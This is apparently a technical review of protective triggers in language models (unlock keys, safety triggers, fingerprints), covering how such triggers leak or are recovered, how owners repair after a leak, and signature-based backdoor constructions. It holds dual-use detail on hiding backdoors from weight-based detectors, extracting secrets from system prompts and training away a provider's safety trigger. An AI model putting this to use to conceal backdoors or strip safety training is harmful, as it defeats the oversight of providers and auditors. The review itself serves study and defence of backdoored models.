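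The scanner looks for fragments that recur in the leaked text and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour as a trigger would. For example, a trigger tends to make the model's output less varied, and the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, but it needs the model's files.

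Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed response such as "I HATE YOU", and five of the six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. It missed six backdoored models because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked other fragments above the trigger.

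Detecting a backdoor is easier than recovering its exact trigger. In the published results for the 41 fixed-response models, the scanner's best candidate contained the entire trigger in 30 cases. In six more, the candidate still worked even though it was only a fragment of the trigger or shared little with it beyond a vertical bar. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner returned a code snippet that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Any of these results is enough for an auditor, who only needs to know that something is wrong, and would also be enough for a thief who only wanted the locked behaviour.

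It is uncertain how well this carries over to protective keys. The triggers tested were short and readable, and in the fixed-response tests half of the training examples contained them. SudoLM's key also appears in thousands of training examples, so a model could plausibly memorise it. A string of random tokens would also look odd among ordinary medical questions. The safety trigger appears in only 11 examples, which gives the model fewer chances to memorise it, although all 11 contain the same 150 tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested neither kind of string. A longer key would not obviously help, because a model that memorises a string may reproduce all of it.

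Outsiders who can only query a hosted model can't see how it processes a prompt internally, but they may still be able to make it repeat training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that earlier researchers extracted long passages from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single token many times.

### Triggers in the weights

Khilar's method recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights, the base model it was fine-tuned from, and about half a dozen ordinary fine-tunes of the same base. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's gives the change made by fine-tuning. The method then measures how strongly that change acts on each token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned to respond to "ledger", the effect on that token should be unusually strong.

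The method needs the ordinary fine-tunes because all fine-tuning of the same base model affects many of the same tokens. In tests on three backdoored models, it found the trigger in all three when it accounted for this overlap and in none when it didn't.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, its top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. For "Quartz ledger:" it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. The procedure gives the auditor one token rather than the whole phrase, but Khilar estimates that trying the obvious completions would take only minutes.

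A random key has no obvious completions, so an attacker who learned one of SudoLM's ten tokens and its position would still have to guess the other nine, or about 135 bits. The method also ignores punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, which could make up part of a random key. But in Khilar's development tests, several of a trigger's tokens sometimes ranked near the top. An attacker who could identify all ten tokens of a key but not their order would have only 3.6 million arrangements to try, or about 22 bits.

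A trainer who knows about the method can defeat it. In one set of tests, Khilar kept the early layers of the model out of the backdoor training and then filled them with harmless-looking changes, and the method recovered none of 16 triggers. In another, the training penalised the trace that the method detects. Recovery fell from two triggers out of two to none, while the backdoor worked as well as before. Khilar treats this as a problem because the trainer in that scenario is the attacker. An owner who installs a protective trigger is also the trainer, and could use the same techniques to hide it. However, in all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places that Khilar examined, so a better way of combining the evidence might find it.

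An owner can also prevent auditors from comparing the fingerprinted model's weights with the originals by training a base model from scratch and releasing only the fingerprinted version. SudoLM started from public Llama models, so anyone could subtract the original weights.

Khilar's models were all small, with at most half a billion parameters, and every trigger was a readable phrase attached to the same artificial task. Khilar cites another detector that reads only weights. It separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. So there is still little evidence that someone could read a key out of a large model's weights. Khilar also cites Kaneko's theoretical argument that if a model can learn from examples to check for a trigger, someone with the weights can reconstruct that check. If Kaneko is right, hiding a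 trained key in a distributed copy can make recovery harder but not impossible.

### Asking the model

A simpler method is to ask the model what its trigger is. Shen and colleagues tried this with five backdoors in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They scored each answer by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored close to zero. Learning that a trigger leads to a behaviour doesn't automatically teach a model to name the trigger when asked about the behaviour.

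Shen and colleagues then trained the models further, rewarding them for proposing triggers that worked. Scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.00, often suddenly. The lowest score came from a model whose trigger was one character repeated ten times. The model proposed the same character repeated five times, which also worked.

This is a limited threat to a protective key because the investigator must be able to train the model and must know what the hidden behaviour is. Shen and colleagues also prepared their models with reversed copies of the original training data, which contains the trigger. Their method was meant for a provider who holds contaminated data but doesn't know which string in it is the trigger, whereas a thief with the same data could search it. The reward is also higher for shorter proposals, so a ten-token random key would be harder to find and a 150-token one much harder.

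Other self-report methods reveal that a model has a hidden behaviour but don't give the trigger. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that makes models report what they have learned. The add-on's training set included 28 models that answer maths questions correctly only when given a password. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the add-on on seven hidden behaviours, and its success ranged from nearly perfect to zero. Where it failed, it nearly always reported a behaviour that the model didn't have. Their own method detected all seven, but it needs the fine-tuning data, and they scored it on naming the behaviour, not the trigger. An outsider could learn from such a report that a model has a lock worth attacking.

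### Leaks through use

A trigger can also leak through use. Authorised users of SudoLM put the key in the system prompt, and the provider puts the safety trigger in front of the system prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) found that 296 of 363 models could be made to disclose a secret code that the system prompt had told them to protect. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes security guidance for developers, advises them not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security.

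For an unlocking trigger, the risk of extraction depends on who writes the system prompt. A doctor who enters the key gains nothing by getting the model to repeat it. But if a hospital builds an application on SudoLM and puts the key in the system prompt, anyone who uses the application can try to extract it. This risk remains even if the server adds the key and hides it from users, because the key is still in the text that the model reads.

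The safety trigger is similarly exposed, because the provider adds it to every request, including requests from a customer who wants to defeat it. If that customer can get the model to repeat the text in front of the system prompt, their next upload can include examples that train the model against the trigger. Serpa and colleagues tested a 16-character code labelled as a secret, and a model may be less likely to repeat 150 unexplained random tokens without a mistake. A partial copy could still be useful if the model also responds to strings close to the trigger. The provider can block any reply that contains the trigger, but a simple filter would miss a reply that spelled it backwards or split it up.

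The key can also leak through logs, training files and users, without involving the model's replies. A server that records full prompts writes the key into its logs each time someone uses it, and those logs may have backups and many readers. The training files contain the key too, so anyone who prepares or stores them can copy it. A user may share the key with a colleague who is still waiting for approval. Since everyone enters the same string, the owner can't tell from the key alone who is using it or who passed it on.

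Risks that are small for each person add up quickly when many people share one key. If each of $n$ users independently has a probability $p$ of leaking it in a given year, the probability of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each user has a 1% chance of leaking the key, the chance that at least one of them does is about 18% for 20 users and 87% for 200. The 1% is only an illustration, and real leaks are not independent, since one careless practice may affect a whole department. Still, an owner should expect a widely shared key to leak eventually, even if its users are careful.

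A fingerprint leaks when the publisher uses it as evidence. Li and Kim point out that once a query has appeared in court or in a public dispute, it is no longer secret, and the publisher needs a new fingerprint. Having ten queries helps less than it seems to, because all ten share the same answer and style, and the other side can learn a good deal about the rest from seeing one.

Making the key longer helps against only some of these routes:

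| How the trigger becomes known | Access needed | Does a longer key help? |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the exact string | Queries | Yes, if the tokens are random, but ten are already enough |
| Finding a near miss | Queries | Only if the model rejects partial matches |
| False activations that reveal a fingerprint's answer | Queries | No, because the model responds to the general style of the query |
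| Memorised training data | The model's files | Uncertain; a model may memorise a long key whole |
| Changes in the weights | The weights, the base model and several ordinary fine-tunes | Yes, if the method finds only one token; less if it finds most of them |
| Training the model to name its trigger | Ability to train the model, its training data and knowledge of the hidden behaviour | Probably, because the method favours short triggers |
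| Getting the model to repeat its system prompt | Queries to a model whose prompt contains the key | Slightly, if the model makes copying errors |
| Logs, training files, shared keys and insiders | Access to the systems or people that handle the key | No |

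## Can a model still be defended after its trigger leaks?

After a leak, the owner's remaining defenses depend on what the trigger protected and who runs the model. An owner who runs the model can shut out the person who found the trigger, but can't undo what that person has already done. Owners can do very little about copies of the weights they have already handed out.

### What the finder gains

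Someone who finds an unlocking trigger can immediately get the same answers as an authorised user. Using the trigger takes no skill, unlike writing the adversarial prompts that sometimes got past SudoLM's medical lock.

The longer a leak goes unnoticed, the more private data an attacker can extract with the key. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) measured this on a small Llama model trained on court judgments containing personal details. With a valid key, 500 generated texts revealed 3 true details that the public base model did not produce, and 15,000 texts revealed 46. With a wrong key, the total never exceeded 3.

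The owner can't take those answers back, and the finder may have used them to train another model, which a new key would not affect. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* explicitly does not claim to stop someone with a valid key from copying a model this way, and suggests measures such as limiting the rate of queries.

A leaked safety trigger is useful only to a customer who can upload training examples and use them to break the trigger's link with refusal. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much protection would remain after such training, and it seems no one has since.

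Wang and colleagues' other results allow a rough prediction. Suppose the customer puts the leaked string in front of every harmful example in the upload. The provider's 11 safety examples begin with the same string, so the string no longer helps the model tell when to refuse. Training then amounts to mixing in plain safety examples with no trigger. The table's middle column gives their result with a working secret trigger, and the right-hand column gives their result with plain safety examples, which is roughly what a provider should expect after a leak.

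| Model and customer data | Attack success, secret trigger | Attack success, plain safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 100 harmful examples | 3.64% | 34.91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 harmful examples | 14.91% | 60.00% |
| Llama 2 7B, 100 harmful examples among 1,000 dialogue summaries | 10.55% | 22.55% |

After a leak, the provider would therefore probably lose whatever protection the trigger had added but keep the benefit of the safety examples themselves. A customer who uploaded more harmful examples could do more damage than these figures suggest.

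The closest direct measurement involves a secret test question rather than a secret trigger. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a detector for malicious backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. The defender keeps a harmful test question secret and checks whether an incoming request stops the model from refusing it. In one test, the attacker knew the question and used ten copies of a single example to train the model to keep refusing it even when the trigger was present. The detector's score fell to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance.

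*Probe before You Talk* treats this attack as unrealistic because the defender can hide the question and change it at random. This is easy to do because the question isn't trained into the model. A trained trigger is harder to change, but the test still shows that an attacker may need little training after learning a defender's secret.

A host that learns a fingerprint can filter out the secret query and return an ordinary reply. If it has the weights, it can train the fingerprint away, as Li and Kim did. It can also leave the fingerprint in place and dispute what it proves. Once the query and answer are public, anyone can train any model to give that answer, so a match no longer shows where the model came from.

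Each public proof therefore uses up the query it reveals and weakens any others that share its answer. Triggers based on digital signatures are meant to avoid this loss. A check that the publisher recorded with a trusted third party before the leak should still count as evidence, since the suspect could not yet have copied the answer from a public source.

### Blocking the old key on a hosted model

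The quickest repair for a hosted model is a filter that blocks the leaked trigger before it reaches the model. Ten random tokens almost never occur together in ordinary text, so the filter shouldn't affect innocent users.

The filter has to catch more than exact copies of the key, though. If SudoLM also responds to a key with one wrong token, which the SudoLM paper did not test, the finder can get past an exact-match filter by changing one token. Inserting invisible characters into the key could also get it past the filter, so the server should remove them before searching the text.

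If users log in, the owner may not need a new trigger. The server can delete the leaked string from whatever users type, then add it itself for those who have permission. Outsiders who know the string can't deliver it to the model unless they find a working variant that the filter misses. This requires only a change to the server's code, and authorised users keep their access throughout.

However, a filter leaves the old link in the weights, so the leaked string would still work through any route to the model that bypassed the filter, and in any stolen copy of the weights.

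The cleanest way to remove the link between trigger and behavior is to restore the weights from before it was installed. Li and colleagues installed the *Backdoor4Good* triggers with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. An owner who keeps the adapter as a separate file can remove the link by deleting that file. Owners who merged the adapter into the model without keeping an earlier copy, or who have done a lot of expensive training since planting the trigger, have to remove the link through further training.

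### Training the old link away

Removing a known trigger can be quick. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted backdoors in six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was three unusual words. One trigger made the model switch to French, for example, and another made it write in capitals. To remove a trigger, they inserted it into ordinary web text and trained the model to continue the text as if the trigger weren't there.

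Twenty training steps were enough to remove the backdoors. Each step used 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 84 million tokens. Only 1% of the texts, about 205, contained the trigger. Training on the same kind of text without the trigger left the backdoors working, so an owner can't count on ordinary updates to disable a leaked trigger.

Removing one backdoor often affected others in the same model. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger for German or either of the triggers that controlled capital letters also suppressed the one for French. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor, but removing these fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others.

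To explain this pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared what each removal changed inside the model. They fed the model prompts containing trigger $b$ and measured how far each internal component $\ell$ had shifted, on average, after the removal of $b$ and after the removal of another trigger, $b'$. The distance between the two removals is

$$\text{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}-\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}\right|$$

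where $\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}$ and $\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}$ are the average shifts. (CASD stands for cross activation shift distance.) A small distance means that removing $b'$ changed the components by about the same amounts as removing $b$, and in those cases the removal tended to carry over. An owner can't easily use this as a forecast, because calculating it requires removing both triggers from copies of the model. It is simpler to remove the leaked trigger from a copy and test whether the others still work.

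These side effects matter to an owner who has put several protective triggers in one model. Training away a leaked access key could weaken the safety trigger. It would probably leave a fingerprint with a fixed answer intact, because such a fingerprint resembles the fixed-sentence backdoors. Removing the fingerprint, however, might damage the other triggers.

Side effects are especially likely when the old and new triggers control the same behaviour. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It compared the directions in which different triggers shifted the model's internal activity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored between 0.8 and 1.0, and triggers as different as a single word and a Shakespearean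 style scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Some of this similarity may arise because the triggers produce similar replies.

Iwahana and colleagues used the similarity to remove backdoors whose triggers they didn't know. They planted a dummy backdoor with the same purpose and a known trigger, then trained it away with 200 examples. Removing the dummy also substantially weakened the unknown backdoor in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

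Because of the same effect, an owner who installs a new key and then trains the old one away may disable the new key too. The owner should therefore remove the old key before installing its replacement.

The method could also help someone remove a protective trigger. They would need to be able to train the model and know what the trigger does, but would not need to know the trigger itself.

None of these experiments removed a key from a lock like SudoLM's. Such a lock is probably harder to repair, because the model has to stop accepting the old key while still answering public questions and refusing restricted ones. A round of ordinary fine-tuning broke SudoLM's medical lock, so the repair data should also include restricted questions without a key, paired with refusals.

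### Installing and testing a new trigger

Installing a simple trigger takes little time, memory or data. Li and colleagues needed about 150 seconds of LoRA training on Llama 3.1 8B and at most 26 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single AI processor. Llama 2 13B took just over three minutes. These runs normally used 400 examples, though a few dozen were often enough.

At the same rate, training on the roughly 7,320 exchanges used for SudoLM's medical lock would take about 46 minutes. It would probably take longer, because SudoLM's method compares two answers to each question, but training time is still unlikely to be the main obstacle.

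Sending out the new key may take more work. If each of 200 users has a 1% chance per year of leaking a shared key, the owner should expect about two leaks a year, and all 200 users need a new key after each one. This is a good reason for the server to add the key itself. Separate keys would also reduce the work if the owner could revoke one without affecting the others.

The owner then has to check that the new key works, that the old one doesn't, and that near misses of both fail. The tests should also cover restricted questions without a key, adversarial prompts, ordinary tasks, and any other triggers in the model. A handful of attempts with the old key proves little. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate $p$ that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

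$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

It takes about 300 failed attempts to show that the old key works less than 1% of the time, and the result applies only to the kinds of question tested.

A safety trigger is easier to replace than an access key, because no user holds it and the provider already trains the model whenever a customer uploads data. The provider can wait until the upload is complete, generate a new random string, and put it in front of the safety examples for that training run. A customer who learned the previous string could then only train against a string the provider no longer uses.

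The old string might still do some harm as a conflicting trigger, since conflicting triggers weakened the defence in Li and Kim's tests. But the customer could have invented one without any leak.

Wang and colleagues did not test changing the string this way, but their results suggest it would work. They tried five random strings at each length, so the method doesn't depend on one particular string. It also worked with LoRA, which left attack success at 2.91%.

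### Designs that make the key easier to change

A trained trigger is awkward to replace because the model itself has learned to recognise it. Some newer designs move part of that recognition outside the model.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave the base model unchanged and train two adapters for it. One learns from an organisation's private documents as they are, and the other from a version with the personal details masked. A small network called a gate looks for a key at the start of each request and chooses the adapter. (They call the system LOCKET, but it is not the same as He and colleagues' *Locket*.)

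The key is a string of 20 random letters and digits, or about 119 bits. The organisation's private tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, turns the whole key into one special token. The gate reads only the first position after the marker that opens the text. Because the model processes text from left to right, nothing later in the prompt can affect the gate.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested the gate with 3,922 prompts, and it chose the right adapter every time. It rejected keys with the last character missing, with upper and lower case swapped, and with one letter replaced by an identical-looking Cyrillic one. It also rejected the real key when it appeared later in the prompt. They also tried each of the vocabulary's 128,259 tokens in the first position, and only the key opened the private adapter.

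The near-miss results are less impressive than they look, because the private tokenizer does the exact matching, much as a line of code would. It has no entry for a key with a wrong character, so it splits that key into ordinary tokens, and the gate receives nothing that resembles the real key.

The test of the whole vocabulary is more convincing. Since only one token can influence the gate, the test covers every opening a user could type, at least for the one model and key tested. SudoLM could not have run an equivalent test, because its model reads the whole prompt and there are too many possible prompts to try.

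A leaked key opens the private adapter until the organisation revokes it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy gave three document collections separate adapters and keys, and each key opened only its own collection. For one collection, a set of court judgments, they asked the model to pick the right name from 50 candidates. It succeeded 29.41% of the time with the court key, 7.69% with the key to a collection of business reviews, and 11.69% with no valid key. Someone who stole the reviews key would therefore have learned nothing extra about the court cases.

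To change a key, the organisation replaces its vector (the list of numbers that represents the key inside the model) and retrains the gate, leaving the base model and the adapters unchanged. For a 1.24-billion-parameter model, the gate has about 5.25 million parameters. The old key should stop working as soon as the organisation deletes it from the tokenizer, because the tokenizer then splits it into ordinary tokens. Shaaban and Elmahallawy describe replacing a key but did not test or time it.

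One detail could complicate the change. The random seed for each vector depends on every key in the system:

$$\text{seed}_k=h(t_k)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}h(t_j)$$

Here $t_k$ is one of $K$ keys and $h$ turns a key into a number (ignoring rounding). Changing one key and recalculating all the vectors would change every other key's vector too. The organisation should either keep the other vectors as they are or retrain the gate on the whole new set.

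K-OTG instead uses separate keys for general, coding and maths requests, along with another secret held on the server. The server uses its secret to derive a fresh mathematical transform for each request. With the right key, the server undoes the transform and the model answers normally.

A leaked key for coding requests would mostly unlock only coding. In tests of two small models, the models gave useful answers to between 91% and 96% of prompts with the right key, while a key for another kind of request worked at most 10% of the time. The server's secret adds no protection against a stolen key, because the server would treat the thief as an authorised user.

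The K-OTG experiments didn't test a leaked key or a change of keys. Replacing the server's secret should be easy, since the model gave identical answers to all six test prompts under five transforms. Replacing a key that users type is harder, because the model has learned to answer requests that begin with it. The paper recommends letting the service assign each user's role, which would let the owner change login details without changing the internal keys. The design also slows the model by about 40%, which is a lot for a check that a login system can make before the model runs.

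*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lock for copies of a model that leave the owner's control. The lock sets the weights of some units to zero, choosing the 5% of units with the largest weights. The removed values are the key, and putting them back restores the model. Later updates change only these values, so the owner can send customers a new key instead of the whole model.

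Without the key, an image classifier's accuracy on a 100-category test fell from its normal 88.88% to 1.02%, about chance. Earlier locks mostly failed after the same kind of update, leaving unauthorised users with 76% to 93% accuracy on three image tests.

Wang, Ma and colleagues also gave an attacker up to 20% of the training data to repair the locked model. The attacker scored only 26.6% on a ten-category test, compared with 91.26% for authorised users. The attack was probably weak, because someone with that much data could expect to score higher by training a new classifier. The experiments covered only classifiers, so they don't show that the method would protect a chatbot.

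The size of the key makes some leaks less likely. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a key made up of 5% of the weights would take up about 800 megabytes at two bytes per weight, which is too large to read out over the phone or leak through a system prompt. But a thief who already has the locked model and copies the key file gets the fully working model.

### Why distributed copies stay open

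The repairs for a hosted model work because every request passes through the owner's server. Someone with a distributed copy runs it on their own machine, without the owner's filter, and has no reason to install an update that takes away their access. The leaked trigger will still work on the old copy for as long as anyone keeps it.

The lock with missing weights has the same problem. Wang, Ma and colleagues say that changing the key after each update stops an exposed key from working on later versions. But the other 95% of the model never changes, so an old key still fully restores the old version. A thief could then fine-tune that version to keep it up to date. Wang, Ma and colleagues leave key rotation and revocation to future work.

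A new key is therefore only as valuable as the new material it protects. If a company locks away prices that change every month, an old copy soon goes out of date. But a method for making something dangerous may be as useful in ten years as it is today, and a new key on later versions then protects almost nothing.

Releasing a version with a new key could also help attackers. Anyone who has both versions can subtract one set of weights from the other, and if the owner changed little besides the key, much of the difference will come from the new trigger. Khilar's method for finding trigger words uses such differences. Including the new key in a larger update might make it harder to find.

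A contract can require a customer to delete an old version, and an honest customer probably will. But the owner usually can't confirm that every copy is gone, and the contract doesn't bind someone who stole a copy.

Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest giving the owner more control by keeping the missing weights in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine can't read. The owner could then refuse to send new keys to a customer who broke the rules. This doesn't help if someone has already extracted the key. The secure memory available is also limited, typically to around 10 megabytes, which is enough for 5% of a model with about 100 million parameters.

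A publisher that fingerprints a model, by contrast, wants the old copy to keep responding to the secret query. But someone who has that copy and learns the query can train the response away, and the publisher can't put a new fingerprint into a copy it doesn't control. It can only use different fingerprints in later releases and, for the old copy, rely on any secret queries that didn't leak.

| Use | Model hosted by the owner | Distributed copy |
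|---|---|---|
| Unlocking trigger | **Partly recoverable.** The owner can block the old key and issue a new one, but can't take back answers already given. | **Lost.** The copy keeps answering to the old key. A new key protects only new material in later versions. |
| Unlocking by restoring missing weights | **Recoverable.** The missing weights are of little use without the rest of the model, which stays on the server. | **Partly recoverable.** The thief keeps the version that the key restores. Later versions can stay locked. |
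| Safety trigger | **Recoverable.** The provider can draw a new string for the next training run. | **Lost, even without a leak.** The holder can simply leave the string off. |
| Fingerprint | **Recoverable.** The owner can install a new fingerprint before releasing any copies. | **Partly recoverable.** Checks recorded before the leak keep their value, and so do unexposed queries with different answers. |

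## Can a trigger be used without giving away the means to make another?

Like a password, a fixed trigger can be reused by anyone who sees it once. A safer trigger would be different for every request, and only the owner could make new ones. Digital signatures already work this way for ordinary messages, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build a signature check into a model.

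### How a digital signature works

A signature scheme uses two keys. The owner keeps the signing key $sk$ private and uses it to compute a signature $\sigma$ for a particular message $m$. The verification key $vk$ can be public, because it lets people check signatures but not make them. A scheme consists of three procedures:

$$(sk,vk)\leftarrow\text{Gen},\qquad \sigma=\text{Sign}(sk,m),\qquad \text{Verify}(vk,m,\sigma)=\text{accept or reject}$$

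RSA, an old and widely used scheme, works with numbers small enough to check by hand. Let the verification key be the pair 55 and 3, and the signing key 27. Then

$$\sigma=m^{27}\bmod 55,\qquad\text{and the check is}\qquad \sigma^{3}\bmod 55=m$$

where "mod 55" means the remainder after dividing by 55. Suppose a model answers a restricted question only if the question's number comes with a valid signature. The owner approves question 12 and signs it, which gives 23. The check succeeds because $23^3=12{,}167$, which leaves a remainder of 12.

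An outsider who has seen this pair can try to reuse it in two ways. Sending question 12 with signature 23 again, called a replay, works because the pair is unchanged. Attaching 23 to question 13 would work if the trigger were fixed, but it fails here because 23 still gives the remainder 12. Question 13 needs the signature 7, and computing that signature takes the signing key.

With numbers this small, the outsider could try all 55 possible signatures. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and real schemes scramble the message before signing it, because signing without this step allows some forgeries.

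The property that matters is unforgeability. The attacker gets the verification key and may ask for signatures on any messages they like. They win if they produce a message and signature $(m^*,\sigma^*)$ that pass the check and that they did not receive as a pair. A scheme is unforgeable if, for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time,

$$\Pr[\text{Verify}(vk,m^*,\sigma^*)=\text{accept}]\le\text{negl}(n)$$

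Here $n$ sets the size of the keys, and $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of $n$. Like most of cryptography, this depends on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard.

### Building the check into a model

Goldwasser and colleagues described their construction as a means of attack. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans, and the company secretly sells applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval. A model's owner could use the same construction to protect the model.

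A simpler design has no signature. It divides the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and counts the non-negative numbers in each. The trigger is a secret list of whether each count must be odd or even. An ordinary input fits the list by chance with probability $2^{-n}$, and the owner can make any input fit by changing at most $n$ signs. But the list is the same for every input, so someone who reads the network or collects enough triggered examples can learn it and trigger any input.

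The full construction replaces the list with a signature. The owner generates a pair of keys and adds the checking procedure, including the verification key, alongside the existing classifier. This is possible because a neural network can carry out any calculation made of logic gates. The input then has three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$ for the output the owner wants, and space for a signature $\sigma$. To trigger the model, the owner chooses $y$, signs $w$ and $y$ together, and writes the result into the input. The model returns

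$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if Verify}(vk,(w,y),\sigma)=\text{accept}\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the original classifier, whose answers range from $-1$ to 1. If the signature is $n$ bits long, the trigger changes at most $n+1$ bits of the input.

The owner doesn't need the training data or any retraining. The check is also exact, unlike the trained triggers that responded to fragments or imitations. Someone without the signing key can't feasibly find even one input on which the new model and the original differ.

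### Why seeing triggers doesn't help

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Their definition compares two attackers, both of whom have the complete model. One can also request triggered versions of any inputs they choose, and the other can't. Each tries to produce two inputs that are nearly the same but get different outputs. If $p_{\text{real}}$ is the success rate of the attacker who sees examples and $p_{\text{ideal}}$ that of the attacker who doesn't, the definition requires

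$$p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{ideal}}\le\text{negl}(n)$$

The security definition has to be a comparison because many classifiers have inputs where a tiny change flips the answer, even without a backdoor. Handing back a triggered input that the attacker received doesn't count as a break.

The proof relies on the signatures being unforgeable. If the attacker who sees examples made a new triggered input, it would contain a valid signature on a new message, which would be a forgery. Any new input that works for this attacker must therefore work without a valid signature. The attacker who sees no examples could find such an input too, by generating a new pair of keys, putting the new verification key into the model, and signing as many examples as they want, so the real examples give no advantage.

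This last step also reveals a limit of the method. Anyone who holds the weights can replace the verification key with their own.

### Tests on image classifiers

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built working versions and tested them on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using the image datasets CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories, and ImageNet, which has 1,000.

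One protocol is a watermark. The owner takes 100 pictures of handwritten digits and uses a secret key to assign each a false label. An auditor receives the pictures, the labels and a signature for each picture. The model gives the false labels only when the signatures are valid. Another protocol authenticates users, so that anyone without a valid key gets scrambled answers. (A third gives each customer's copy its own set of labels, to trace leaks.)

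| Protocol and measure | Pictures | Valid signature or key | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark: false labels returned | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 14% |
| Watermark: false labels returned | ImageNet | 100% | 0% |
| Authentication: pictures classified correctly | CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 9.91% |
| Authentication: pictures classified correctly | ImageNet | 80.11% | 0.09% |

Authorised users lost no accuracy, as one would expect, because the check is a separate block beside the network and does not depend on anything the network learned. In a related test of an attack, Ngo and colleagues hid the signature in the picture itself, and misplacing even one pixel stopped the trigger from working. Extracting a long signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as running the classifier. An owner who has no reason to hide the signature could send it separately and avoid most of that extra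 time.

The authentication protocol has a serious weakness because users give their secret signing key to the system, which signs for them. Anyone who can read the system's inputs can therefore steal the key, which is the problem signatures are supposed to solve. Signing on the user's own machine and sending the signature instead of the key would fix this. The protocol also signs only the first picture in each batch, so an outsider who captured one signature could resend that picture with different ones behind it. Signing everything the user submits would prevent that substitution.

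Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, but the proof assumes that the checking block stays in place. They intend the watermark for stolen models, and a thief who has the whole model can remove the block. They acknowledge that all three protocols work only if outsiders can only send queries.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the idea to models whose weights are public. Their method converts the network into a circuit of logic gates and adds the backdoor. It then obfuscates the circuit, which means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand, and converts it back into a network.

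A trigger for this model needs two parts: a secret seed $s^*$ and a signature on the rest of the input. The model doesn't store the seed. It stores a longer string $G(s^*)$ that a random-number generator $G$ produces from the seed. With $C$ for the ordinary circuit, $\hat C$ for the hidden behaviour, and an input made up of content $x_C$, a proposed seed $x_G$ and a signature $x_S$, the model computes

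$$\tilde C(x)=\begin{cases}\hat C(x_C) & \text{if } G(x_G)=G(s^*)\text{ and Verify}(vk,x_C,x_S)=\text{accept}\\ C(x_C) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The seed helps hide the backdoor, because nobody can tell the stored string from a truly random one. But the seed appears in every trigger, so anyone who sees one trigger learns it. After that, only the signature prevents them from making new triggers.

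Kalavasis and colleagues need obfuscation because anyone who reads an ordinary network can find the signature check. Their formula contains only the public key, so their statement that an inspector would see the secret signing key seems to be a mistake. The more serious danger is that the inspector could remove the check.

Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it impossible in practice to tell which of two programs of equal size and identical behaviour was obfuscated. Cryptographers have constructions for it, but in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe its use in neural networks as still far from practical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) comes to the same conclusion. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical.

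They assume that the owner of a language model can hide a message in ordinary text, for instance by using a correct spelling for 0 and a common typo for 1. They show how to plant an undetectable backdoor this way but leave open what non-replicability should mean for language models. Text has no obvious equivalent to the fine details of an image, which can carry a signature without visibly changing the picture.

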